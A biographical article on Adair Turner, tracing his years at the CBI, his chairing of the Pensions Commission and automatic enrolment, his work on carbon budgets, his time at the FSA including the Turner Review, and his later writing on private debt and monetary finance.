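# Adair Turner: his career in business, pensions, climate policy and financial regulation, and how he came to write about automation

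## From Cambridge to the Pensions Commission, 1974–2006

Adair Turner, Lord Turner of Ecchinswell (born 1955), is a British businessman and economist who has run the country's main employers' federation, redesigned its pension system, and chaired its climate advisory committee and its financial regulator. He is cited in debates about automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people were paid to do. He argues that as machines take over productive work, more people will move into zero-sum activity, which is work that determines who gets existing income or wealth but adds little or nothing to the total.

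### Business and the employers' federation

Turner read history and economics at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, and earned a double first, the top class in both parts of the degree. He was president of the Cambridge Union, the student debating society, and chaired the university's Conservative Association. After graduating in 1978 he taught economics part-time. In 1981 he joined the Social Democratic Party, a centrist party that four former Labour cabinet ministers had just founded.

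Turner started his business career at the oil company BP in 1979, moved to the American bank Chase Manhattan the same year, and joined the management consultancy McKinsey in 1982. He became a partner there in 1988 and a director in 1994, and built up the firm's practice in Eastern Europe and Russia.

He left McKinsey to become director-general of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a post he held from 1995 to 1999, according to the UK Parliament's list of his appointments, *Lord Turner of Ecchinswell*. The director-general is the federation's full-time chief executive, who runs its staff, lobbies ministers on tax and employment law, and speaks for employers in public. Turner used the position to campaign for British membership of the euro and became one of its best-known advocates in business, though he later said he had been wrong. He accepted the principle of a minimum wage, which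 the Labour government elected in 1997 had promised to introduce, but argued for a cautious starting rate.

From 2000 to 2006 he was vice-chairman of Merrill Lynch Europe, part of the American investment bank. From 2002 to 2006 the former employers' spokesman also chaired the Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on the minimum wage.

In *Just Capital* (2001), Turner defended open markets as the best available source of prosperity and argued that governments remained free to tax, redistribute and pay for public services, despite claims that globalisation had taken that choice away. He expected information technology to shift employment towards face-to-face services more than to reduce the total number of jobs. He later gave up the idea that growth should be the main goal of policy, but he continued to support combining markets with deliberate redistribution, as the pension reform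 also did.

### The problem the Pensions Commission measured

In 2002 a British worker could expect a basic state pension that rose each year with prices. Wages usually rise faster than prices, so the pension was shrinking relative to wages. Margaret Thatcher's government had cut the link to earnings in its first term. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, had dealt with the resulting poverty by topping up the poorest pensioners' incomes with means-tested benefits. Private employers were also closing their final-salary schemes, which promise a pension based on pay and length of service.

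Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, wanted an independent body to take pensions out of party politics. The government announced the Pensions Commission on 17 December 2002, and it had started work by April 2003. Blair, the Chancellor Gordon Brown and the Work and Pensions Secretary each nominated one commissioner. Turner chaired the commission, and the other members were Jeannie Drake, a trade unionist, and John Hills, a professor at the London School of Economics. Much of what is known about how the commission worked comes from the Institute for Government's *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010), the record of a seminar with Turner, other participants and their officials.

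The Treasury agreed only on condition that the Commission look at private saving and leave the state pension alone. The commissioners secured wording that let them examine how the state pension affected private saving, which brought most of the subject back within their remit. The final report was not due until well after the 2005 election, and some in government saw this as a way to shelve the issue.

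Turner, Hills and the head of the secretariat had never worked on pensions. With six analysts, they went back to the original data and built their own forecasting model, an approach the seminar's participants attributed to Turner's years at McKinsey. They decided to publish the facts first and the proposals a year later, although they had agreed the outline of the proposals by the summer of 2004.

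The first report appeared on 12 October 2004. Its most damaging finding was that 54% of private-sector workers had no pension beyond the state's by 2004, up from 46%. Estimates of how many people were saving too little vary with the definition. A summary from the time, Management-Issues' *Work more save more or die poor*, gave 12 million workers over 25, while Okello's (2025) review for the Pensions Policy Institute, *20 years on*, gives about 9 million.

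Turner reduced the response to four options, which The Independent's *Turner's choice* set out the day after publication. Pensioners could become poorer relative to everyone else, taxes and national insurance contributions (the payroll levy that funds the state pension) could rise, people could save more, or they could retire later. The Commission calculated that if nothing else changed, pensioners' incomes would fall by about 30% relative to average incomes by 2035.

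Turner (2005) works through the simple arithmetic behind the list in *Demographics, Economics and Social Choice*, a slide presentation from March 2005, between the two reports. In a population of constant size, the number of workers per pensioner equals the years people work divided by the years they are retired. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 has 45 working years and 15 retired ones, a ratio of 3. If people live to 85 and still retire at 65, the ratio drops to 45 divided by 20, or 2.25, and each worker has to support a third more pensioners. Raising the retirement age to 68¾ gives 48.75 working years and 16.25 retired ones, which returns the ratio to 3.

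If longer lives were the only change, people could pay for them by working for about three-quarters of the extra years. Falling birth rates are harder to offset, because if the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, the same later retirement leaves the ratio at 2.55.

Private saving does not avoid this problem either, which surprises many people who favour invested pensions over tax-funded ones. Turner illustrated the point with a parable about an island where 500 workers each spend half their time fishing and half building a boat, which they sell to the next generation when they retire. If that generation has only 250 members, they need only half the boats, and the price of a boat in fish collapses. Pensioners who own shares and bonds are in the same position, because they too live on what current workers produce and are willing to hand over. On this argument, extra saving helps only if it raises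 total saving in present and future generations and does not merely change the form of pensioners' claim on workers' output.

### Why automatic enrolment

Until then British policy had relied on people choosing to save. The same presentation lists five reasons why they had not: complexity, distrust of the industry, means-testing, the cost of selling pensions, and behavioural bias, meaning people's tendency to put off a decision even when delay leaves them worse off. Turner marked the first three as fixable, at least in theory, put a question mark against cost, and wrote "No" against behavioural bias.

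The Commission had evidence for the last two. It estimated that only 0.5% of people decided how much to save in the way economics textbooks assume, by weighing future income against present spending. For nearly everyone else, saving depended on whether the state enrolled them, whether their job came with a pension, or whether a salesman approached them. Salesmen did not approach small firms, where running a pension required an annual charge of 1.5 to 2% of the fund, against 0.1% at a company the size of Unilever. The higher charge consumed about 30% of the eventual pension.

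The idea of automatic enrolment came from America. In an interview for *Lord Turner profile* (Greenwood, 2022), Turner recalled looking at data on 401(k) plans, the workplace savings accounts common in the United States, where some employers signed up new staff automatically and others waited for them to apply. Hills knew the economic theory, and Richard Thaler of the University of Chicago was beginning to write about such defaults. Turner remembered the team's reaction as "This is almost certainly the answer, isn't it?" Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs the worker up and a worker who objects has to opt out, so the habit of doing nothing, which had kept people from saving, keeps them in the plan.

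People could leave the scheme, so it stopped short of compulsion, about which the Commission found public attitudes ambivalent. The scheme also posed a moral problem, because under the existing rules a low earner might save for decades and then lose means-tested benefits worth much of the resulting pension. According to Robinson, in *The naked truth about pensions*, three-quarters of the current workforce would be drawing such benefits by 2050. A government that enrolled these people by default would be steering some of them into a bad deal without telling them. Enrolling people by default therefore required a state pension high enough to keep most of them off means-tested benefits, which in turn required more tax or a later pension age. The Treasury had tried to treat these questions separately.

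### The proposals, and one saver's sums

The second report came out on 30 November 2005. The Commission wanted the basic state pension to rise with earnings from about 2010. To help pay for this, the pension age would rise from 65 to 66 by 2030, 67 by 2040 and 68 by 2050. The principle was that each generation should spend a similar proportion of adult life in retirement. In future, people would build up entitlement through residence, so those who had spent years caring for children or relatives would no longer lose out.

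For private pensions, employers would enrol their staff either in a good scheme of their own or in a new National Pension Savings Scheme with charges of 0.3 to 0.5% a year. Contributions would total 8% of earnings within a band, with 4% from the worker, 3% from the employer and 1% from the government in tax relief. Some accounts put the worker's share at 5% because they include the tax relief.

Under the band in force in 2026, contributions apply to earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, which is £23,760 for someone who earns £30,000. The worker gives up £950.40 a year of take-home pay, the employer adds £712.80 and tax relief adds £237.60. The total is £1,900.80, exactly double what the worker gives up. Opting out would add £79.20 a month to the worker's take-home pay and forfeit the same amount from the employer and the state.

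Because of the lower limit, the headline 8% contribution comes to 6.3% of total pay for someone earning £30,000 and only 3.8% for a part-time worker earning £12,000.

Charges also affect the size of the pot. If the same £1,900.80 goes in every year for 40 years and earns 3% above inflation before charges, an annual charge of 0.3% leaves about £134,000 in today's money. A charge of 1.5%, typical for a small firm before the reform, leaves about £103,000.

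The Commission did not intend 8% to be enough by itself. Together with the reformed state pension, it was supposed to give a median earner retiring in 2053 between 45 and 48% of previous earnings. Voluntary saving, up to a total of 16%, would raise that to between 60 and 66%, which the commissioners thought enough to maintain a person's standard of living.

### Getting it agreed

Raising the pension age had been almost taboo in British politics. The Commission tested the idea on the public at day-long meetings in several cities. Turner told Greenwood that in the morning participants voted for a "mathematically impossible combination": no rise in national insurance, no rise in the pension age, and a pension linked to earnings. The organisers then showed them the figures on life expectancy and saving, and let them argue in small groups. By the evening, they voted for a combination that was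 possible. Polling beforehand had found 80% of participants sceptical about a later pension age, and those at the Institute for Government's seminar heard that most had changed their minds by the end of the day. After six hours with Turner's slides, the participants no longer represented the electorate, but the meetings showed ministers what they needed to know, that the trade-off could be explained.

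Every powerful group had to make a concession. The unions had to accept a pension age of 68, which is hard on manual workers. The Treasury had to pay for the earnings link, and employers had to contribute to pensions for workers whom many of them had never paid anything towards. Turner's old federation broadly supported the package, but in February 2006 it asked that employers, as well as workers, be allowed to opt out. That would have removed the matching payment from the people the scheme was for. The Commission kept the employer contribution in its final report of April 2006. Turner expected it to add 0.6% to private-sector labour costs and about 1% at small firms. The Independent reported that he wanted the government to find ways to ease the cost for small firms.

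The argument was rougher inside government. The Treasury wanted to lead its own pension reform. Blair spent five or six hours a week on the issue, and John Hutton, the Work and Pensions Secretary, refused to accept a halfway compromise.

### What became law, and what happened

Parliament passed most of the Commission's proposals. The Pensions Act 2007 restored the earnings link, cut the number of years needed for a full basic pension to 30, and set the pension age to rise to 68 by 2046. The Pensions Act 2008 required employers to enrol workers aged between 22 and the state pension age in a workplace pension, and set up the proposed low-cost national scheme as the National Employment Savings Trust. Cross-party support for the 2008 Act helped it survive the change of government in 2010. Enrolment began in 2012 with the largest employers, and minimum contributions reached the full 8% in 2019.

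Later governments changed the state pension more than the Commission had proposed. Since 2011 it has risen by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, a rule known as the triple lock. The pension age has also risen faster than Turner proposed. It is already 66, will reach 67 in 2028 rather than 2040, and is due to reach 68 between 2044 and 2046.

Saving changed more than anything else. In 2012, 47% of British workers belonged to a workplace or private pension scheme; by 2018 it was 76%, according to official statistics cited by Massala and Pearce in *How to develop and implement reform that lasts*. The government prefers to count only employees who qualify for automatic enrolment, of whom 89%, or 21.7 million, were saving in 2024. Between 8 and 10% opt out, fewer than people close to the Commission had expected. Participation had been falling before 2012 and rose as employers began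 enrolling their staff, so automatic enrolment probably caused most of the increase. The evidence for Turner's influence on the state pension is weaker. One specialist Okello interviewed thought ministers would have had to reform it anyway, because the earnings-related part was becoming too expensive.

### Is 8% enough?

The most common criticism of the reform is that it got people saving, but not enough. The Resolution Foundation's *It's time to complete Britain's pensions revolution* calculates that a typical earner can now expect the state pension and default contributions to replace 51% of earnings, against a target of 67%. That 51% is slightly more than the 45 to 48% the Commission intended those two sources to provide. The commissioners assumed voluntary saving would provide the rest, but it never grew as they had hoped. The assumption was awkward, since the case for automatic enrolment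 rested on the finding that people do not make active decisions about pensions.

The legal minimum contribution has become a norm. A third of eligible private-sector employees, and half of the lowest-paid, receive only the minimum, according to *Pensions 2050* (2026). This is the interim report of the Second Pensions Commission, which the government set up in July 2025 to revive Turner's work. Drake is a member again, alongside the businessman Ian Cheshire and the academic Nick Pearce, who co-wrote the favourable account of the first reform with Massala. *Pensions 2050* finds that 15 million people, 43% of the working-age population, are on course to miss the target incomes that the first Commission set.

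Raising the minimum contribution is probably the right remedy for middle earners. The case is weaker for low earners, because the state pension already replaces much of their pay and a higher contribution takes money from them in years when they may need it more. For this reason, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries told the Second Pensions Commission that it supports an increase only if it is phased and aimed at particular bands of earnings (IFoA, 2026). An increase would also add to the costs of employers, who have recently absorbed higher minimum wages and national insurance. Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge policy institute, warns that another charge could damage jobs and the consensus behind the scheme. The commission has already said that any change in rates would have to wait until after the current parliament. Its recommendations are due in 2027.

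Turner told Greenwood that the self-employed were "unfinished business", since automatic enrolment needs an employer with a payroll. About 4 million people are self-employed, and only 17% of them save into a pension. He also thought the Commission should have been tougher with the pensions industry, which had lobbied to stop the new national scheme from taking large contributions and transfers. He was most critical of George Osborne, who as Chancellor announced in 2014 that savers would be free to withdraw their whole pot at retirement. The Commission had assumed that most people would turn their savings into an income for life. Turner called the change bad policymaking, done without research in the weeks before a Budget. He suggested requiring people to buy an income that starts at 85, so that nobody who lives long runs out of money.

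### The peerage

Turner became a life peer on 7 September 2005, twelve weeks before the Commission published its proposals. A life peer sits in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, and cannot pass the title on. Turner sits as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party's group and takes no party's voting instructions.

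## The climate committee and the financial regulator, 2008–2013

From September 2008 until 2012 Turner chaired both the Committee on Climate Change (CCC), which advises the government on emission targets, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated Britain's banks and financial markets. He had chaired the CCC since it started work in shadow form in March 2008. That post was part-time, and the work resembled that of the Pensions Commission, with independent experts doing the calculations and ministers making the decisions. The FSA soon took far more of his time.

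### Carbon budgets

A carbon budget is a legal cap on the greenhouse gases that the country may emit over five years. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the committee recommends the level of each budget, the government proposes one and Parliament votes on it. The committee then reports every year on whether the country is on course to meet it. The first three budgets covered 2008 to 2022, so companies planning power stations could see the limits about 15 years ahead.

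The Act also needed a target for 2050. Since 2003 the government had been aiming to cut emissions by 60%. In October 2008 the committee advised ministers to aim for at least 80% below the 1990 level, in its *Advice on the long-term (2050) target for reducing UK greenhouse gas emissions* (2008). It published its full reasoning that December in *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008).

The committee started with the goal of keeping expected warming by 2100 as close as possible to 2°C and the chance of reaching 4°C below 1%. That meant the world could emit no more than 20 to 24 billion tonnes in 2050, about half the level at the time. Shared equally among everyone expected to be alive in 2050, that would be 2.1 to 2.6 tonnes a person. Britain emitted about 800 million tonnes in 1990. An 80% cut would leave 160 million, or a little over 2 tonnes for each of the roughly 75 million people expected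 to live there by 2050.

The committee acknowledged that equal shares are an ethical choice. They don't account for what each country emitted before 2050, an objection that poorer countries have long raised. The committee defended equal shares on practical grounds, saying it could not imagine a global deal that let rich countries stay well above the sustainable average. It estimated the cost at 1 to 2% of national income in 2050, and at less than 1% in 2020, equivalent to losing half of one year's growth.

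The committee proposed two sets of budgets for the years to 2022. The "interim" set would cut emissions by 34% between 1990 and 2020 whatever other countries did, and the "intended" set would raise the cut to 42% once governments had agreed a global deal. *Building a low-carbon economy* (Fankhauser, Kennedy and Skea, 2009), a paper by two members of the committee and its chief executive, records that Parliament set the first three budgets in spring 2009. The caps were 3,018, 2,782 and 2,544 million tonnes, slightly tighter than the interim proposal. The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 ended without a binding treaty, and the 42% cut never became law.

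Britain met all three budgets. The recession after 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 made this easier, but electricity generation also changed faster than the committee had thought realistic. It had hoped for 30% renewable power by 2020, and the share reached 43%. It had also advised that no coal-fired station should run beyond the early 2020s without equipment to capture its carbon. Operators never installed that equipment on any scale and closed the stations instead, the last in September 2024. Progress was much slower in insulating homes, which the committee had counted among the cheapest measures.

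In June 2019 Parliament replaced the 80% target with net zero, meaning that by 2050 the country may emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the atmosphere. The main parties agreed on the Act until October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it.

### What went wrong in the banks

Turner became chairman of the FSA on Saturday 20 September 2008. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed the previous Monday, he recalled in his last big speech as chairman, printed in *FSA's Lord Turner "brutally honest" about failure of banking regulation* (Financial Planning Today, 2012). Within a month the government had put public money into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Lloyds and HBOS, and the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, had asked Turner to explain the crisis and propose new rules. The FSA published his response, *The Turner Review*, in March 2009.

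Turner's explanation begins with China, Japan and the oil exporters, which were earning far more from trade than they spent abroad. China in particular put its surplus into government bonds, which pushed down the return on safe investments. In 1990 an investor could earn over 3% above inflation on a British or American government bond, but by the mid-2000s the return was below 2% and sometimes only 1%. Low interest rates fed a boom in lending, and British mortgage debt rose from 50% to more than 80% of national income in the decade to 2007. Pension funds and insurers searched hard for investments that paid slightly more than government bonds without seeming much riskier.

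Banks met that demand with securitised credit. A bank bundles thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. In theory this makes banking safer by spreading the risk of default among many investors, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said in April 2006. When the loans went bad, however, most of the losses fell on banks and similar firms, which had been buying one another's securities, repackaging them and borrowing against them.

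Many of these firms had financed long-term assets with loans that they had to renew every few weeks or even overnight. They assumed that they could always sell the assets if lenders withdrew, but this quickly proved wrong. According to IMF figures in the Turner Review, a firm with $100 of asset-backed securities could typically borrow $95 to $97 against them in April 2007, but only $40 to $50 by August 2008. It had to raise the difference by selling assets while other firms were selling too.

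The banks and their regulators had relied on a measure called value at risk. A bank uses its daily gains and losses over, say, the past year to find the loss it exceeded on only 1% of days, and holds capital equal to some multiple of that figure. After a calm year the figure is low, so the bank can take bigger positions. By this measure, risk appeared low in spring 2007. The calculation also assumes that a bank's own sales do not move the market, which is roughly true when one bank sells on an ordinary day but false when all of them sell at once.

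Turner thought such methods rested on a broader belief that market prices reflect a rational assessment of value. Economists had good evidence that nobody can reliably predict share prices from their past movements. He argued that this does not make the prices right, since a price can be unpredictable from day to day and still be far too high for years. The price of insurance against bank default supported his argument, because it was near a historic low just before the crash. Those prices had ranked the banks sensibly, with Northern Rock riskier than most, but investors had missed the danger to all of them.

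### Why thin capital is dangerous

Most of Turner's remedies concerned capital, the funding a bank gets from its shareholders and never has to repay. Suppose a bank has lent £100, using £98 from depositors and other lenders and £2 from shareholders. If borrowers default on £2, the loans are worth £98, the bank still owes £98 and its capital is gone. Any further loss falls on the depositors and other lenders, so they have a strong reason to withdraw their money at once. A bank that started with £10 of capital would still have £8 after the same loss.

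Thin capital does damage even when the bank survives. A bank with £4 of capital that loses £2 has £2 left against £98 of loans. If it wants to return to a 4% ratio and cannot find new shareholders, it has to cut its lending almost in half, to £50. The bank that started with £10 could restore its 10% ratio after the same loss by shrinking its lending to £80. When many banks cut back together, sound companies lose access to credit, the economy contracts and more borrowers default.

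The international rules, which supervisors negotiate in Basel, Switzerland, effectively required shareholders' capital of only 2% of assets after weighting for risk. Mortgages had long counted at half their value, so banks needed £1 of this capital for every £100 of home loans. Most large banks held well above the minimum. The requirement for trading assets could be much lower. One large bank in the Review's examples had 57% of its assets in its trading book in 2007 and had to hold capital equal to just 0.1% of them.

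Turner wanted to double the 2% minimum and require several times as much capital behind trading. Banks would also build an extra buffer in booms and draw on it in recessions, so that the rules would restrain lending when it grew too fast but not when it was collapsing. A simple cap on total assets would guard against errors in the risk weights, and regulators would check whether each bank could survive a sudden loss of funding.

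He also wanted someone to watch the financial system as a whole. In 2005 the Bank of England concentrated on inflation and the FSA on individual firms. Neither connected the trade deficit, the growth of credit and the rise of mortgage banks that depended on short-term borrowing, and neither had a tool for responding to them.

Banks objected that holding more capital would make loans more expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. Turner partly agreed, but argued that a bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders and lenders should accept lower returns, which offsets some of the cost. He thought the rest was worth paying because another collapse would be so expensive.

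### From the Review to Basel III

In April 2009 the G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules between countries. Turner sat on the board's steering committee and chaired its committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, which worked on banks too big to fail and on lending outside the banking system. The Basel supervisors agreed their own standards, Basel III, in 2010.

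| | Before the crisis | Turner's proposal, 2009 | Basel III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shareholders' capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | 2% | 4% | 4.5%, plus a 2.5% buffer for bad times |
| Extra buffer in booms | None | 2–3% | Up to 2.5% |
| Cap on total assets | No international rule | Yes, level left open | Capital of at least 3% of total exposures |
| Liquidity | No international minimum | Stress tests and a stock of liquid assets | Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, plus a rule on stable funding |

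The table somewhat overstates Turner's influence, since American, Swiss and Bank of England officials were also pushing for similar reforms. His proposal for a reserve in banks' published accounts, which would have lowered reported profits in good years, did not become part of Basel III.

Turner thought Basel III was a great improvement but still too weak. In November 2011 he told Maddox and Elwes, two editors of the magazine Prospect, that banks had once operated with capital of 20 or 25% of their assets, and that he would go well beyond Basel III if he were designing a system from scratch. He held back because banks that had to raise their capital ratios quickly might do so by cutting lending in the middle of a slump.

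The economist John Kay proposed instead that deposit-taking banks should hold only government debt, so that the state could let everything else fail. Turner replied that this would protect depositors but would not solve the larger problem of the supply of credit to the economy swinging from excess to shortage. He did support the milder proposal of John Vickers's banking commission to ring-fence high-street banking from investment banking. His concern with the quantity of credit became central to his later work on private debt.

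### "Socially useless"

In August 2009 Prospect published *How to tame global finance*, a discussion between Turner and four people who knew the industry well. Paul Woolley, a former fund manager then at the London School of Economics, asked how a business that merely turns savings into investment had grown so large. Turner agreed that parts of it had grown larger than was useful to society, especially the trading of bonds and derivatives. He said of financial innovation, "I think that some of it is socially useless activity."

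Turner, when asked about bankers' bonuses, called the demand that someone "do something" about them a populist diversion. He argued that high pay came from high profits, and that the best way to reduce those profits was to require more capital for trading. If that was not enough, he was "happy to consider" a tax on financial transactions, an idea usually credited to the economist James Tobin. He added that global agreement would be very difficult. Much of the press reported that he wanted Britain to impose the tax alone, but Prospect's *Adair Turner* (2009) pointed out that he had never said this.

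The reaction in the City, London's financial district, was furious. Angela Knight of the British Bankers' Association complained that Turner's proposals might threaten the City's future, according to the journalist Ian Fraser. The Tax Justice Network's *Britain's regulator calls much of City "socially useless"* (2009) quotes a government official as saying that if Turner had views on tax "perhaps he should go and work in the Treasury".

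Some of the criticism was more substantial. John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, said during the discussion that he had no more idea of the right size for finance than for the cosmetics industry. He argued that if finance had attracted too many people, the cause was excessive profit, and regulators should look at competition and pricing. The writer Oliver Kamm argued in Prospect that nobody knows in advance which financial products will prove useful, and that profit is the only objective test. He cited derivatives, which let exporters insure against currency movements and had helped banks absorb the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Kamm also expected traders to escape the tax by moving deals offshore or relabelling them.

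Turner answered in September at the Mansion House, the Lord Mayor of London's residence. "I do not apologise for being correctly quoted," he told the bankers, according to Prospect's *Adair Turner addresses Mansion House*. The Tax Justice Network (2009) reported that one guest guessed 60% of the room would willingly have shot him.

Turner answered the argument from profit in the same speech, part of which The Independent printed as *Admit it*. He said that finance can create demand for itself. More trading can make prices more volatile, and customers then need protection against that volatility, which the industry sells them. He had also said in the Review that customers often cannot see what they are paying. In either case, a product can make money without benefiting the economy, so profit is a poor test of its value.

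This answers Kamm's general point better than Gieve's. Turner admitted that he did not know the right size for finance, or whether the world would be better off with fewer credit derivatives or none. He therefore preferred high capital requirements to a list of banned products. City A.M.'s *Adair Turner calls for limits on speculation* later reported him saying that "economically useless" would have been the better phrase. He took the argument further in his 2010 Robbins lectures. The European Commission proposed a transaction tax in 2011, but member states never agreed on one.

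### The FSA's own record

The FSA's worst failures came before Turner. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied on short-term borrowing, suffered a run in September 2007. An internal audit published six months before he arrived found that supervisors had left the bank without a plan for reducing its risks and had put off its next full assessment for up to three years. HBOS, which had also relied on short-term borrowing and had lent recklessly on commercial property, was already negotiating its rescue by Lloyds when he took over.

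The FSA under Turner handled the aftermath badly. In December 2010 it closed its investigation of RBS, which had taken £45 billion of public money, with a brief statement that it would punish nobody. After protests from MPs, it published a full report a year later. In it, the FSA blamed its own supervision as well as the bank's managers, above all for buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after very little checking. On HBOS, the FSA pursued only one senior executive, Peter Cummings. In 2015 Andrew Green, a barrister whom the FSA's successors had asked to review that decision, concluded that the FSA should have considered investigating others.

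The FSA paid its staff about £20 million in bonuses in 2008–09, which was embarrassing because it was criticising banks over pay. It maintained that it had to compete with the City for skilled people.

The FSA's next problem was Libor, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Traders had been skewing the estimates to benefit their trading positions, and during the crisis some banks understated them to look healthier. The FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, but American regulators had begun asking questions in 2008. In March 2013 an internal review found that the FSA had received 26 messages between 2007 and 2009 that referred directly to this understatement, and that staff had failed to act on them.

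Turner never denied the failures. In his 2012 speech he spoke of "deficient rules, deficient structure, and dangerous culture", according to Financial Planning Today. In the FSA's defence, he told Maddox and Elwes that it had inherited "a sort of 50 year-long giant intellectual mistake". Regulators everywhere had let capital dwindle because they believed that markets had become better at managing risk. Prime ministers and chancellors had also pressed the FSA to go easy on the City, and the law required it to consider London's competitiveness. He said that ministers and the business press would have attacked the FSA if it had demanded more capital in 2006. He did not claim that he would have done better, and admitted that he had not seen the crisis coming.

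The defence is convincing on the international capital rules, which no single regulator could rewrite, but it is weaker elsewhere. The Review itself reports that national regulators could already demand more than the Basel minimum, that Canada capped its banks' total assets at 20 times their capital, and that Spain had made its banks set money aside in good years since 2000. Canadian and Spanish officials took these steps even though they had read the same economics. A mistaken theory of markets also does not explain why nobody followed up the Libor messages.

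### The governorship and the end of the FSA

In 2012 Turner applied to succeed Mervyn King as Governor of the Bank of England. Most commentators expected Paul Tucker, one of King's deputies, to get the job. In November the Chancellor, George Osborne, chose Mark Carney, then governor of Canada's central bank.

By then Osborne was abolishing the FSA, a plan he had announced in opposition. Turner's public position on this had shifted since the 2009 discussion, when he called the division of responsibilities "the least important issue" and thought the FSA and the Bank could simply work together more closely. Two years later he told Maddox and Elwes that he had always had an inkling that bank supervision belonged with the central bank, though he would not have chosen to reorganise in the middle of a crisis.

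Turner chaired the Financial Services Authority until it was abolished on 1 April 2013. A new Prudential Regulation Authority within the Bank of England took over bank supervision, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority took over consumer protection and market regulation. The Bank also gained a Financial Policy Committee to monitor the financial system as a whole. The committee now sets the extra capital that British banks must build up in booms.

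## The Institute for New Economic Thinking and the Energy Transitions Commission, 2013–2026

After the FSA closed in 2013, Turner joined the New York-based Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) as a senior fellow. The financier George Soros had set it up in 2009 with a pledge of $50 million. The venture capitalist William Janeway and Jim Balsillie, former joint head of the company that made the BlackBerry, also gave money. INET funds research and conferences by economists who doubt that markets correct themselves. Turner had drawn a similar conclusion from the financial crisis.

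Turner became chairman of INET's governing body in 2015, according to a World Bank biography, and held the post until January 2019. The institute's profile still lists him as a senior fellow. During these years he gave his lectures on robots and wrote his columns on zero-sum work, but his main project was a book about debt.

### Between Debt and the Devil

The Turner Review had dealt mostly with the fragility of banks. In *Between Debt and the Devil* (2015), Turner argued that making banks safer was not enough, because too much private debt can cause a long slump even if the banks survive.

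His argument starts from the fact that banks create money when they lend. He called the common textbook account, in which banks collect savings and pass them on to borrowers, "largely fictional". When a bank grants a £200,000 mortgage, it credits the buyer's account with £200,000, which the buyer then pays to the seller. Nobody else's savings have fallen, so the economy now has £200,000 more money and £200,000 more debt. Capital rules and the supply of willing borrowers limit how much banks can lend, but the amount people have already saved does not.

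Banks in rich countries lend mainly against property. *The Great Mortgaging* (2014), by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, found that mortgages had grown from about 30% of bank lending in 1900 to about 60%. Most of that money buys buildings that already exist, on land whose supply hardly changes, whereas in the standard account of lending a company borrows to build a factory and repays the loan from the factory's output.

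More lending therefore pushes up the price of land. Higher prices make owners feel richer and make lenders think their loans are safer, so both sides agree to even larger loans. Turner also attributed unnecessary debt to inequality, which leads poorer households to borrow to maintain their spending, and to the trade imbalances he had described in the Turner Review.

Before the crisis, economies seemed to need credit growth to be much faster than income growth. Suppose private debt starts at 100% of national income and grows by 10% a year, while income grows by 5%. After ten years, debt is 159% of income.

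Eventually prices stop rising, and households and companies that have borrowed too much cut their spending to repay. Because one person's spending is another's income, incomes fall and the debts remain hard to repay. Tax revenue also falls, and the government borrows more. Japan went through this after its property crash of the early 1990s, when companies spent years paying off loans while public debt climbed. Turner showed that total world debt, relative to output, was higher in 2013 than ever before.

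Turner wanted regulators to restrict the quantity of credit to prevent another boom. A mortgage that carries little risk for the bank may still add to a dangerous level of private debt across the country, so he proposed setting banks' capital requirements according to the risk their lending posed to society. He also favoured limits on how much people could borrow, though none of these measures would help countries that already had too much debt.

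### Monetary finance

Turner proposed that those countries use monetary finance, in which the central bank creates money to pay for public spending or for payments to households. The devil in his title comes from Goethe's *Faust*, where Mephistopheles persuades an emperor short of funds to issue paper money. Jens Weidmann, then president of Germany's central bank, had cited the scene in 2012 as a warning. Turner thought a small, controlled amount of monetary finance was less dangerous than years of stagnation or another surge of private borrowing.

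Suppose a government wants to give 50 million adults £1,000 each. The central bank credits the government's account with £50 billion, and the government transfers the money to people's bank accounts. Their banks then hold £50 billion more in reserves, the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank. The government has issued no bonds that it must later repay.

Ordinary public borrowing can have a similar effect, but Turner feared that people would save part of the money because they expected higher taxes later. He also thought monetary finance would work better than quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds from investors. Quantitative easing works largely by raising the prices of shares, bonds and houses, so it favours people who own them.

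The obvious danger is that a government that had once paid for a tax cut by creating money would want to do it again before the next election. Governments that printed money to cover their deficits caused the hyperinflations in Germany in 1923 and Zimbabwe in 2008. Turner took this objection more seriously than any technical one. He proposed that an independent central bank committee, like those that set interest rates, approve each operation and decide its size based on the outlook for inflation. Politicians had already given up control of interest rates because they might misuse it, and he thought they could accept the same limit here.

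Turner's favourite precedent supports only part of this. From 1932 Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, had the central bank buy the government's bonds directly, and the economy recovered quickly. Army officers murdered him in 1936 after he tried to restrain military spending, and government borrowing and inflation then rose out of control. Modern central banks have much stronger legal protection, but a parliament can repeal it.

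Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, thought the proposal went too far for a different reason. In *Helicopter money* (2016), he and two co-authors argued that the money is free only while interest rates are zero. Once the central bank wants to raise rates, it normally has to pay interest on reserves. At a rate of 4%, the £50 billion in the example would cost the state £2 billion a year, much as if it had borrowed the money. Turner's solution was to make banks hold some reserves that earn no interest. The banks would then bear the £2 billion cost and pass at least some of it on to their customers.

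Other critics thought he had been too cautious. *Turner's monetary economics*, a review from Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a British group of Keynesian economists, praised his account of banking but called his policies conservative. The reviewer objected that Turner accepted the need for some public spending cuts or tax rises once government debt was high. Keynes had argued that spending which puts people back to work also raises tax revenue, which closes much of the deficit. The reviewer also disliked leaving the decisions to central bankers, many of whom had believed in the ideas that led to the crisis.

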